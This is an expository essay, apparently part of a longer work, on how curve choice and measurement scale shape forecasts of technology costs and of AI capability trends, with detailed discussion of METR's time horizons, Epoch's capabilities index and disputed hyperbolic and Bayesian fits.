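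A cost floor would also have been hard to detect. Suppose a product starts at $100 and has a floor of $10, while the part of its cost above the floor shrinks at a continuous rate of 10 percent a year. An exponential that keeps the initial rate of decline is only 6 percent too low after ten years and about 25 percent too low after twenty. In a single technology as volatile as solar modules, errors of that size would be hard to distinguish from random variation. Averaged over many technologies, they would show up as slower progress than forecast at long horizons. Farmer and Lafond did find this pattern, but in too few series to tell whether floors caused it.

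The comparison also did not include curves that accelerate. Nagy and colleagues cite earlier work in which information technology improved faster than exponentially over long periods, and they suggest that Moore's law may hold only over shorter periods.

Wright's law allows for a slowdown because it ties costs to production. If solar production grew at its historical rate and then stayed at a constant yearly level, cumulative production would take about 3 years to double, then 6, then 13. Over those 22 years, Wright's law implies that costs would fall by 55 percent, while Moore's law implies 93 percent. The hindcasts are little help in choosing between these forecasts because they include hardly any periods when production levelled off.

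Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that if solar and wind power kept growing at their current rates, they would be the only sources of useful energy by about 2036, so growth must slow before then. They forecast that solar electricity will cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050 using Moore's law, and $12 to $15 using Wright's law with plausible scenarios for future construction. They consider this difference small compared with the uncertainty of the forecasts, and say it is still an open question which method is better.

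### Forecasting the parts of a cost

The same study finds a floor for the cost of wind power by splitting that cost into parts. Turbines have become about 4 percent cheaper each year since 1980. The remaining costs of building a wind farm, which include installation and permits, vary a lot but have shown no downward trend. If that continues, the total can't fall below these remaining costs. Baumgärtner and Farmer put the floor at about $35 per megawatt-hour and expect a cost of $43 in 2050. They suggest that larger turbines produce cheaper electricity but are harder to install. For solar power, modules and the remaining costs have both fallen by about 12 percent a year, so their forecast has no floor.

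This raises a problem for Moore's law like the one Feller found for the logistic. If two parts of a cost fall exponentially at different rates, the total does not fall exponentially. Its percentage rate of decline slows as the slower-falling part becomes a larger share of the cost. Fitting one exponential to the total and fitting a separate exponential to each part may therefore give similar results for past costs but very different forecasts.

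The wind floor isn't strictly circular, because the method could have shown a decline in the remaining costs, as it did for solar. Baumgärtner and Farmer also removed the most recent wind data and found that forecasts from the earlier data were statistically consistent with it. But they still assume that these remaining costs, which have not fallen so far, will not fall by 2050. For the worldwide trend in module costs, they rely on the earlier hindcasts, which went no further than 20 years ahead in the main results.

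*The structure of technological learning* (2026), a study of machines that make hydrogen from water, likewise argues that parts of a technology can get cheaper for different reasons, and that forecasters should understand those reasons before choosing an experience curve. It notes that nuclear reactors have become more expensive worldwide as experience with them has grown, although evidence from South Korea suggests that costs can fall within one country.

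A forecast depends even more on the choice of curve when there is no cost record. Nobody has yet built a commercial fusion power plant, but *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) uses Wright's law to estimate how the cost of parts such as magnets and lasers will fall as factories make more of them. The standard treats the speed of that fall as uncertain but requires the exponent to be negative. A forecast made this way is circular about whether costs will fall, because no permitted exponent could make them rise as they did for nuclear reactors.

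## How the measure of AI progress limits the shape of its trend

Forecasters of population or cost had natural units, people and dollars, and only had to choose a curve. AI capability has no natural unit, so researchers who forecast it must first decide what to plot. That decision can make the trend curved or straight before anyone fits a curve to it.

Suppose the best AI system answers 10 percent of the questions on a test, and the best score doubles every year. After three years it is 80 percent and cannot double again. The score has to level off because it cannot exceed 100 percent, as with an adoption curve, so the plateau may reveal little about AI. If scores go from 90 to 95 to 97.5 percent in successive years, the score is levelling off, but the error rate is halving each year, which is a steady exponential decline.

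An index without a natural unit has the opposite problem, because its maker can give it almost any shape. If an index reads 1, 2, 4 and 8 in successive years, its logarithm to base 2 reads 0, 1, 2 and 3. Both versions rank the systems identically, and nothing about the systems makes one version right. A suitable rescaling can straighten any rising series. For example, labeling each level of capability with the date on which some system first reached it would produce a straight line with a slope of one year per year.

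Lewis (2026), in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, compares measures of AI capability with temperature. One degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale, so we can meaningfully ask whether warming is speeding up. We can't tell whether AI progress is speeding up from scores that only rank systems. A scale chosen because it makes the past trend look straight can still be tested against later systems if its maker fixes it in advance, since those systems can fall off the line.

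### How METR builds a time horizon

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measures AI systems in human working time. Its March 2026 note, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, explains the calculation. METR's suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software, which take people from about a second to more than 20 hours. Software engineers make timed attempts at a task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. For 29 percent of the tasks there were too few valid successes, so METR uses an expert's estimate instead.

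Each AI system then attempts each task several times, typically eight, and either passes or fails. METR fits this formula to the results:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the system completes a task of length $t$. When $t$ equals $h$, the bracket is zero and $p$ is one half, so $h$ is the 50 percent time horizon. The slope $\beta$ controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80 percent horizon is $h/4^{1/\beta}$, which can be much shorter. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, METR's top performer in March 2026, had a 50 percent horizon of about 12 hours and an 80 percent horizon of about 70 minutes.

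The formula is a logistic curve over task length, not calendar time, so it puts no ceiling on progress. Measuring in human time also avoids the 100 percent limit. Researchers can add longer tasks without changing what an hour means, and readers have some idea of what a two-hour job involves. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, call this link to an outside scale the key idea of METR's chart. In practice, the measure still has a limit, because no task in the suite is longer than 30 hours and a system that passed them all would have no measurable horizon.

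METR estimates each system's horizon separately, without using its release date, so the horizons could have stayed flat, risen by a fixed number of minutes a year or varied at random. The exponential trend appears only when the horizons are plotted against release dates, so METR did not build it into the estimates. The logarithm of $t$ in the formula doesn't create the trend either. With enough tasks around the length where a system starts to fail, a curve fitted to minutes instead of their logarithm would cross 50 percent at roughly the same point.

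### Choices that move the newest horizons

The formula matters more near the end of the suite, where there are few tasks. It predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but AI systems occasionally fail them. The fitting program accounts for those failures by making the whole curve shallower, which pushes the 50 percent point towards longer tasks. To test this, METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results on every task under 15 minutes to a success, and the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

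METR also found a mistake in its own program, a penalty that made all the curves too shallow. This had raised the horizons of strong systems and lowered those of weak ones, so it had exaggerated the trend. Correcting it cut recent horizons by up to 20 percent. The note then tries a range of other choices:

| Choice | Effect on the 50 percent horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Other reasonable success curves | Up to about 35 percent lower |
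| Leaving out tasks that are publicly available | 40 percent lower |
| Capping task lengths at 8 hours | Roughly 10 to 15 percent lower |
| Correcting for errors in the human times | Perhaps 25 to 40 percent lower, very uncertain |
| A different sample of similar tasks | Often up to twice as long or half as long |

The measured times for humans to complete the tasks are noisy. METR estimates that 80 percent of individual timings fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. Because of this noise, the longest times are probably overestimates, which would especially inflate the time horizons of the best systems.

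The growth remains under any of these choices. GPT-4's horizon is about 4 minutes, so 12 hours is about 180 times as long, or seven and a half doublings. Cutting the 12 hours by 40 percent removes less than one doubling. But most of these choices lower the newest horizons and affect the older ones much less, and disputes over whether growth is speeding up depend heavily on the newest points.

### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

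METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve, shared by all the systems, that converts human time into difficulty for AI. The curve could take almost any shape as long as longer tasks never became easier. One allowed shape was a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of human time, which is METR's assumption, so the data could have confirmed it.

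The fitted curve is close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. For an AI system, a 20-minute task in this suite is barely harder than a 3-minute one. A small improvement can therefore raise a system's horizon from 2 minutes to 30, which is nearly four doublings. Going from 3 minutes to 30 takes much less progress than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's chart shows the two as equal steps.

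Nguyen and Fithian tested the new curve by grouping similar tasks into families, holding back a fifth of the families at a time and predicting the results on them. Their predictions were more accurate than those from METR's approach on all twelve measures they used. Much of the gain came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for most individual systems the difference was too small to be sure of. The two approaches give nearly the same results for the strongest systems, so the flat stretch changes the middle of METR's trend more than its recent end.

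The families they held back covered the same range of lengths as the rest, so this test can't show how difficulty changes beyond 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect the straight-line relationship to continue there. A forecast that AI will complete month-long tasks must therefore extrapolate both ability over time and the relationship between human time and difficulty. If the curve relating human time to difficulty flattened again beyond 30 hours, horizons would rise sharply even though ability improved at its usual pace. If the curve became steeper, horizons would stall.

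### Exponential in hours, straight in ability

Nguyen and Fithian's statistical model also gives each system an ability score with no unit. With the best choice of zero and unit, these scores matched the logarithms of METR's horizons almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.996$). METR's chart may therefore track ability more closely than it tracks the time tasks take humans. The same progress is roughly a straight line on the ability scale.

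Lewis finds the same thing in METR's raw results, where each additional 6 percentage points on the whole task suite goes with about one doubling of the horizon. He suggests that the exponential comes from people, because the time a person needs grows exponentially with a task's difficulty. For example, he would need weeks with textbooks to answer an exam question that a doctoral student in mathematics could answer quickly, but he doubts that the student is hundreds of times better at mathematics. METR's engineers were about ten times faster than its hired testers at maintenance tasks from METR's code.

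Treating hours as units of capability also leads to odd conclusions. Lewis puts Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 293 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6's at 719. If minutes measure capability, that single update was a larger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. He concedes that time might be the right unit, in which case our intuitions about ability are wrong.

This argument doesn't affect the claim that the length of tasks AI systems can complete doubles every few months. An employer deciding whether to give an AI system two-day jobs needs to know that length in hours and has no use for an ability score. But the claim that *capability* grows exponentially also requires the premise that capability is proportional to the time tasks take humans, which no horizon measurement can establish.

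### Horizons relative to human reliability

Changing the definition of a horizon can change which curve fits best. People fail at long tasks too, so one proposal compares AI systems with METR's human testers instead of with a fixed 50 percent. It fits METR's type of success curve to the human attempts and looks for the task length at which the human curve crosses the AI curve. If each curve is $\sigma(a + b\log_2 t)$, with a negative slope $b$, and the subscript $h$ marks the human values, the crossing is at

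$$H = 2^{(a_h - a)/(b - b_h)}.$$

METR's figures for OpenAI's GPT-5 are $a = 4.1$ and $b = -0.58$, and those for the human testers are $a = 2.55$ and $b = -0.39$. The curves cross at 269 minutes, while GPT-5's ordinary 50 percent horizon is 137 minutes. GPT-5 is more reliable than the human testers on tasks shorter than about four and a half hours and less reliable on longer ones.

An exponential fitted to these crossings doubles every 1.9 months, compared with every 7 months for METR's horizons over the same period. A hyperbola that reaches infinity around the middle of 2026 scored better than the exponential on the Akaike information criterion. For the ordinary 50 percent horizon, the exponential scored better.

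The formula helps explain the difference. Its denominator is the gap between the AI and human slopes, so $H$ becomes infinite as soon as the two slopes match. METR's horizon becomes infinite only if $b$ itself reaches zero, which would mean that longer tasks were no harder than shorter ones. The new measure therefore makes a singularity much easier to reach, though not inevitable, since the slopes might never meet. An infinite $H$ would also prove less than it seems to, because it means that the AI curve stays above the human one at every length, including lengths at which both almost always fail.

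Claude Opus 4.5 came very close, with a slope of −0.40 that put the crossing at 444 billion minutes, or about 840,000 years. The proposal's author warns against reading much into this figure. METR considers its human testers poorly motivated, and if they could have completed half of the hardest tasks instead of the 22 percent the fitted curve implies, the crossing would drop to 36 minutes. We can't learn much about the shape of a trend from a measure this sensitive to one assumption about human effort.

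A critic of the proposal objected that the AI slopes had shown no consistent trend before Opus 4.5. Even among OpenAI's systems alone, time explains only about 30 percent of the variation in slope. The critic also suspected that Opus 4.5's result came from surprising failures on short tasks, and METR's experiment with Opus 4.6 shows how such failures flatten a curve. The author acknowledges that the preference for the hyperbola depended on leaving out GPT-2 and GPT-3 and was sensitive to which systems were included. The formula also doesn't quite predict a hyperbola. The slope gap is in an exponent, so if the gap closed at a steady rate, $H$ would eventually grow faster than any hyperbola.

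### Labour-market tasks and parallel lines

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) studied ordinary office work, using 41 AI systems and more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. The study appeared in April 2026, and the figures here are from its July revision. Workers with experience in each occupation rated the answers, and an answer counted as a success if a manager would accept it without edits.

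Success depended much less on task length than in METR's data. A task ten times as long lowered the log-odds of success (the logarithm of successes per failure) by 0.27, compared with 1.08 when the researchers reanalysed METR's results. To measure progress, they added the release date $R$ to the formula:

$$p = \sigma\big(\alpha + \delta R + \beta\log_{10}t\big).$$

Mertens and colleagues plot the longest task that AI can complete at several success rates. On a logarithmic axis the trend lines are parallel, all doubling every 2.7 months. Solving the formula for $\log_{10}t$ shows that the success rate changes only the height of a line, while the gradient is always $-\delta/\beta$. The formula makes the lines straight and parallel whatever the data, so neither their straightness nor their equal doubling times is a finding. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that the parallel lines follow from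 their specification. They also fitted each quarter separately, which let the slope vary, and got a similar though less precise pattern. This gives the formula some support over the year and a half of data.

The doubling time also depends on how flat the success curve is. On a flat curve, even a slight rise in success rates moves the crossing point to much longer tasks. With METR's steeper slope, the same yearly gain in log-odds would give a doubling time of nearly 11 months. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates.

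The frontier systems' success rate on 1.5-hour tasks was about 70 percent in the third quarter of 2025. The table extends the fitted formula four years beyond that quarter and expresses the result in three ways.

| Quantity | Shape of its trend | Start | Four years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes per failure on 1.5-hour tasks | Exponential | 2.3 | 9.9 |
| Success rate on 1.5-hour tasks | Logistic, with a ceiling of 100 percent | 70 percent | 91 percent |
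| Longest task with 70 percent success | Exponential | 1.5 hours | About 170 working years |

All three rows describe the same fit. The last row goes far beyond the surveyed tasks, nearly all of which took less than a week. The study itself extrapolates success rates and projects 88 to 97 percent on most tasks by 2030. It describes this as an upper bound because progress may slow.

### The Epoch index and its break in 2024

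The research organisation Epoch AI combines dozens of benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) into its Epoch Capabilities Index. The formula resembles METR's. A system's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the system's capability and the benchmark's difficulty, multiplied by a number for how sharply the benchmark separates strong systems from weak ones. Epoch AI estimates all of these values together. Because the index isn't tied to human time, it can combine very different tests, but it has no natural unit.

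Epoch sets the scale by convention, fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026). Lewis notes that GPT-5 scored 2.7 on an earlier version. *FrontierCS 2* (2026) adapts the method for computer science research and sets zero at the system Kimi K2.7.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score began to rise 90 percent faster in April 2024, and its *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the pace went from about 8 points a year to about 15. Moving the zero or changing the size of every point would not change the 90 percent figure, because both rates would change by the same factor. Stretching only part of the scale would change it. If Epoch counted each point below the April 2024 level as 1.9 points, the break would disappear, and every system would keep its rank.

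Epoch rules out such stretching by assuming the same logistic shape for every benchmark. On a typical benchmark, a rise from 27 to 50 percent then counts as one unit of capability, and a rise from 27 to 88 percent as three. Without a fixed shape, Lewis argues, the scores would give only a ranking. He thinks a different shape probably wouldn't change the broad picture. But "90 percent faster" describes progress in these units, so it doesn't mean that AI became useful, or intelligent, 90 percent faster.

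A line with one break includes the unbroken line as the case in which both parts have the same slope, so fitting it did not guarantee finding a change. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also compared several curves, including a hyperbola, on held-out data. It found strong evidence of acceleration since 2023 in three of its four measures, including the logarithm of METR's horizon. For those three, the best description was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models (systems trained to work through a problem before answering) and one for all other models. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep.

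The figure of 90 percent is less certain than the finding that progress sped up, because it depends on early scores that Epoch treats with caution. In Epoch's table, the best score rose from 109 in December 2021 to 125.8 with GPT-4 in March 2023, or about 13 points a year. It then gained only 1.5 points by April 2024, before climbing to 154 by November 2025. The slow pace before the break is therefore an average of fast progress and a year of almost none. Even that slowdown is uncertain, since GPT-4's score could plausibly be from 115 to 133.

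Lewis offers another explanation for the break. Many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared from 2024 on, just as reasoning models did, and they separate systems about 1.5 times as sharply as older benchmarks do. If the index doesn't fully correct for this, steady progress would appear to speed up once the index relied mainly on the new tests. METR's suite has a similar change, from very short tasks to longer projects, at about the point where the horizons speed up. Epoch cites a 40 percent acceleration in METR's horizons in October 2024 as consistent with its own result, but on Lewis's account both could come from the same change in testing. He calls the evidence far from conclusive.

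Some claims about progress do not depend on the choice of scale. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* recommends tracking milestones, and the date on which a system first passes one stays the same if the scale is stretched. A forecast from the index does depend on the scale. If it extends the line after the break, it also assumes that the new pace will hold, and Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* acknowledges that real accelerations may be more gradual than a single break allows.

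## Exponential and faster-than-exponential fits to METR's time horizons

METR's procedure gives each AI system a time horizon, but a forecast also needs a curve for how horizons grow from one system to the next. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure and chose an exponential curve. Other researchers have since fitted METR's data with curves that accelerate, level off or reach infinity.

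### A straight line through twelve systems

The paper's trend covers 12 frontier systems, from OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019, with a horizon of about two seconds, to OpenAI's o3 in 2025, with a horizon of 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons by release date, which amounts to fitting an exponential to the horizons. The horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

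They chose the exponential mainly because it fitted well, with an $R^2$ (the share of the variation that a curve accounts for) of at least 0.96. A straight line in minutes and a hyperbola both fitted poorly. They also considered curves with more parameters, but expected these to overfit a record of only 12 systems.

An $R^2$ of 0.96 is weaker evidence for a constant doubling time than it seems. Horizons grew more than 3,000-fold over the period, and with a rise that large, a straight line accounts for most of the variation in the logarithms even if the growth rate changes. Suppose researchers measure a horizon without error every six months for six years, and its growth rate suddenly doubles after the fourth year. A straight line through the logarithms still has an $R^2$ of 0.97. If the growth rate halves instead, the $R^2$ is 0.98.

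One of the curves that Kwa and colleagues decided against was a double exponential, in which the logarithm of the horizon $h$ itself grows exponentially:

$$\log h = a + b\,e^{c(t+d)}$$

When $c$ is close to zero, this is almost a straight line, so the ordinary exponential is a limiting case. A fit could have shown whether the data favoured acceleration. Omitting that fit is defensible for short forecasts, and simple curves often did better in the contests on telephone data. But a constant doubling time is then an assumption of the forecast.

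The paper is frank about the opposite possibility, that growth will slow. Kwa and colleagues write that, with no sign of levelling off so far, the data give almost no basis for forecasting whether horizons will reach a plateau, at what date, or how long it would last. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page that tracks new results, puts this less carefully. It calls a logistic curve a poor fit because growth has not slowed. A logistic with a distant ceiling would in fact fit about as well as the exponential. The page's other reason is better: with data from only the left side of the curve, small changes in the data can produce wildly different ceilings. (*AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026) nevertheless fitted an S-curve to METR's data.)

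Kwa and colleagues extrapolated the exponential to estimate when AI systems would reach a horizon of one month, or 167 working hours. Their central estimate was mid-2029, with an 80 percent interval about two years wide. They warn that this interval leaves out most of their uncertainty, which comes from future changes in the trend and differences between METR's tasks and real work.

Forecasts based on METR's time horizons depend more on the growth rate than on the current level. OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes, about eight doublings short of a month. At one doubling every 218 days, an earlier estimate of the trend, reaching a month would take 4.8 years. If o1's true horizon were half as long, the forecast date would be only 0.6 years later, but if the doubling time were twice as long, it would be another 4.8 years later.

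### How the starting date changes the forecast

METR's first version of the trend used systems from 2023 and 2024, tested only on longer tasks. Time horizons doubled about every six months across both years, but about every three months with systems from 2024 alone. Kwa and colleagues concluded that no extrapolation from so short a record would be robust, so they wrote 66 very short tasks, most of which take people a few seconds, to measure GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and extend the record back to 2019.

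Kwa and colleagues also extended the recent trend backwards. With the short tasks excluded, the time horizon doubled every 172 days from 2023 onwards. Extended four years into the past, this trend differs from the 207-day trend by a factor of about 2.7, which they considered within the margin of error. This gives some support to exponential growth over the whole period, though the modest difference between the two trends becomes large when forecasters extend them into the future.

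In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and recalculated the trend. The table below shows how much forecasts depend on the trend's starting date. Each forecast begins with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, which had a horizon of 320 minutes on the new suite. The first row uses the doubling time from the 2025 paper, and the others use METR's new estimates.

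| Systems used in the fit | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon in November 2026 | One-month horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 207 days | 3.4-fold | 18 hours | September 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 37 hours | September 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 92 hours | February 2027 |

All three rows use an exponential, but their forecasts differ by a factor of five after one year and about 26 after two.

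The confidence intervals for the first two rows, 166 to 240 days and 107 to 161 days, don't overlap. Part of the gap comes from the new tasks, because the old suite gave doubling times of 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024. The change of suite lowered METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55 percent, which makes the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. But on either suite, starting the fit later gives a shorter doubling time.

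If horizons had grown exponentially at one rate since 2019, the starting date of the fit would make no difference apart from noise. The shrinking doubling times are therefore evidence against a single exponential. They don't show what should replace it, because either steady acceleration or a single increase in the growth rate in 2024 would produce this pattern. A forecaster who fits an exponential from 2024 onward and extends it is in effect assuming that the growth rate rose once and will stay at its new level.

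Reasons for or against that assumption have to come from outside the trend. Kwa and colleagues suggest that developers may have sped up growth by training systems to take long sequences of actions. Such training could keep speeding up progress, or it could give a one-time boost that fades after the easiest gains. They also expect limits on computing power to slow growth somewhat and automation of AI research to speed it up. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January update, predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) takes up a sizable share of spending on computing.

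Doubling times estimated over short periods are also unstable. Kwa and colleagues found about three months for systems from 2024, while Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, against roughly 210 days historically. Few frontier systems come out in a year, so the estimate depends heavily on which ones the analyst includes.

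Horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after the paper was published, according to a January 2026 essay on the measure's limits by one of the paper's main authors. The 207-day trend implied 2.5-fold growth. The paper had mentioned that growth might have accelerated in 2024, and reported that o3 was above the long-run trend by more than chance would easily explain, but its headline forecast used the slower rate.

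In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes facing this choice as a forecaster. In January 2026 she calculated that the long-run trend implied a horizon of slightly less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Because growth might have sped up, she raised her median to 24 hours and put her 80th percentile at about 40. The old suite's doubling time since 2024 would have implied about 60 hours, so her forecast gave very little probability to the faster trend simply continuing. Within weeks, METR's estimate for the next Claude model had reached half her median.

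### A hyperbola fitted in hours

In August 2025, soon after METR measured GPT-5, a LessWrong user called Valentin2026 argued in *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR capabilities estimates* that horizons were heading for infinity. The argument began with an analogy from physics. Near some transitions between states of matter, measurable quantities diverge as a power of the distance to the critical point, and the post proposed that horizons might do the same near a technological singularity:

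$$H(t) = \frac{A}{(t_c - t)^q}$$

Here $H$ is the horizon, $t_c$ is the date when it becomes infinite, and $q$ controls how the curve approaches that date. With $q = 1$, the curve is essentially von Foerster's hyperbola.

The hyperbolas appeared to fit much better than an exponential. For $q = 2$, the total squared error was 0.21, compared with 1.29 for the exponential. But another user, gjm, read the code and found that Valentin2026 had fitted the two curves differently. The program fitted the hyperbola to the horizons in hours and the exponential to their logarithms, then measured the errors of both in hours.

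These two ways of fitting weight the data very differently. Suppose a curve predicts one hour for a system with a two-hour horizon, and two seconds for a system with a four-second horizon. On a logarithmic scale the errors are equal, because both predictions are too low by half. In hours, the first error is 1,800 times as large as the second, and over three million times as large when squared. The program had thus fitted the hyperbola to minimise the same errors used to score it, and the exponential to minimise different ones.

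When gjm fitted the exponential in hours too, its error dropped to 0.11, about half the hyperbola's. The exponential also fit much better on the logarithmic scale. Valentin2026 checked the correction, agreed with it, and added a note to the post saying that the idea had no experimental confirmation so far.

The choice of error scale also affects the exponential's forecast. The curve that gjm fitted in hours doubles every 137 days, much faster than METR's long-run trend, because the latest systems have by far the longest horizons and dominate the fit. Extended back to February 2019, it gives GPT-2 a horizon of about a twentieth of a second instead of two seconds. That is too short by a factor of nearly 40 but adds almost nothing to the total error in hours. Fitting in hours therefore has much the same effect as choosing a later starting date.

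The logarithmic scale seems the better choice for these data because METR's measurement errors are roughly proportional to the horizon. In the January 2026 update, the 95 percent interval for o3 runs from 74 to 201 minutes around an estimate of 121, and the interval for an early GPT-4 runs from 1.6 to 6.9 minutes around 3.5. Both intervals run from about half the estimate to about twice the estimate. A fit in hours gives the most influence to the measurements with the largest errors.

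The hyperbolic fits had another problem, which would have remained even without the coding mistake. Valentin2026 tried several values of $q$, and each gave a different singularity date:

| $q$ | Fitted date of infinite horizon |
|---|---|
| 1 | November 6, 2025 |
| 2 | May 6, 2026 |
| 3 | November 15, 2026 |
| 4 | May 29, 2027 |
| 5 | December 11, 2027 |

Valentin2026 notes that the date for $q = 3$ happens to fall two days after von Foerster's doomsday. The post reports that higher values of $q$ fit better, but it treats 3 as the upper limit, partly because such exponents are usually close to 1 in physics. The limit also rests on a suggestion that systems able to complete month-long tasks could do any cognitive work, so the time horizon should become infinite within a few months of reaching one month.

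This limit on $q$ did much to keep the singularity close. If the singularity date moves away in proportion to $q$, so that $t_c = q\tau$ for some fixed time $\tau$, the hyperbola turns into an exponential:

$$\left(1 - \frac{t}{q\tau}\right)^{-q} \to e^{t/\tau} \quad \text{as } q \to \infty$$

The fit improves at higher $q$, as we would expect if the data were exponential. In the table's last rows, each extra unit of $q$ delays the singularity by about 196 days, and an exponential with $\tau$ of 196 days doubles every 136 days, almost exactly the doubling time of gjm's exponential. The hyperbolas were approximating that exponential, and the singularity date depended on how high the author let $q$ go.

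The earliest date soon proved wrong, since Claude Opus 4.5 came out later in November 2025 with a horizon of about five hours. The exponential fit better than one particular alternative, but the exchange didn't rule out acceleration in general. gjm also fitted a double exponential, which had nearly the same error as the exponential but predicts much faster growth. An S-curve had a lower error with its extra parameters and predicts much slower growth. The data weren't enough to choose among the remaining curves.

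### Four ability trends with similar scores

Moss (2026) made a more thorough comparison in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*. METR estimates each system's horizon, then fits a trend to those estimates. Moss instead used a single Bayesian model to estimate every system's ability, every task's difficulty and the trend over time together. In this model, a task's difficulty depends on how long it takes people, plus a random amount, because tasks of equal length can differ greatly in difficulty for AI. A task one standard deviation harder than usual for its length is as hard as a typical task nearly five times as long.

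The ability $\theta_s$ of system $s$ depends on its release date $x_s$:

$$\theta_s = f(x_s) + \varepsilon_s$$

The curve $f$ is the trend, and $\varepsilon_s$ allows a system to be better or worse than others from the same date. Typical difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, so a linear trend in ability gives an exponential trend in horizons. Moss tried this linear trend and three others. The quadratic accelerates, the power law can accelerate or slow down, and the saturating trend is an S-curve with a ceiling on ability.

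All four described METR's data about equally well. Their predictive scores differed by at most about six points, and their predicted probabilities were almost equally accurate. Their forecasts for the 50 percent horizon differed widely, especially on when it would reach 125 years, which some forecasters treat as enough to automate coding.

| Trend in ability | One-month horizon, mean date | 125-year horizon, mean date | 95 percent range for 125 years |
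|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never | None |

Going from one month to 125 years takes ten and a half doublings. The linear trend completes these doublings in 46 months and the quadratic in 25. Someone who saw only the linear forecast would think a 125-year horizon was very unlikely before mid-2031, but an equally good fit puts the mean date for that horizon a year and a half before then. The forecast is underdetermined, as defined at the start, and Moss discloses this by showing all four curves.

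The power law can fit either acceleration or slowdown, because an exponent of 1 gives the linear trend, a higher one gives acceleration and a lower one gives slowdown. The estimated exponent was above 1, so the best-fitting power law is faster than exponential. But power laws have no upper limit, and the saturating trend scored about as well. Evidence that growth has accelerated so far is therefore compatible with both continued acceleration and an eventual plateau.

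Thomas Kwa, the lead author of METR's paper, welcomed the analysis but noted in the comments that it left out systems from before 2023. Over the full period since 2019, he expected a linear trend or a slightly accelerating power law to fit best. Moss then refitted all four curves to the longer record. Their scores differed by at most about three points, so adding the older systems did not show which curve fits best. It did introduce a kink, around where the newer data begin, that no single smooth curve fitted well. Moss thinks it is probably better to leave the early systems out, which is again a choice of starting date.

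The two also disagreed about METR's horizons at 80 percent success, which Moss considered about ten times too long. For the newest system in the original analysis, METR's figure was 42 minutes. Moss calculated about 110 minutes on tasks of typical difficulty, but only five minutes on tasks picked at random, because unusually hard tasks pull the average down. Moss had assumed that METR measures success on typical tasks, but withdrew that claim after Kwa replied that METR's method comes closer to picking tasks at random, because the curve is fitted to every task of a given length.

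Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, had built a similar Bayesian model and found 80 percent horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that Moss's figure, a tenth of METR's, was so low because it mixed tasks that people had completed under timed conditions with tasks whose lengths METR had only estimated. Those estimates are noisy, and Moss's model treats the noise as real variation in difficulty.

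This dispute affects forecasts less than its size suggests. Switching from typical to random tasks delays the date when Moss forecasts a one-month time horizon at 80 percent success by 20 months on the linear trend and 11 on the quadratic. As with o1, an error in the level shifts the whole curve, whereas a different shape makes the forecasts diverge more over time.

### A singularity date that came from the prior

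Moss also tried a trend that reaches infinity at a finite date, and found that the estimated date hardly moved from its prior. In a Bayesian analysis, the forecaster first assigns probabilities to the possible dates $t^*$. The data then change those probabilities according to Bayes' rule:

$$p(t^* \mid \text{data}) \propto p(\text{data} \mid t^*)\; p(t^*)$$

The last factor is the prior, the left side is the posterior, and the factor between them measures how well each date explains the data. If a singularity in 2029 explains METR's results as well as one in 2035, the results don't change the relative probabilities the forecaster gave those dates. If the same is true of every date, the posterior equals the prior, and any date it gives is the forecaster's own assumption.

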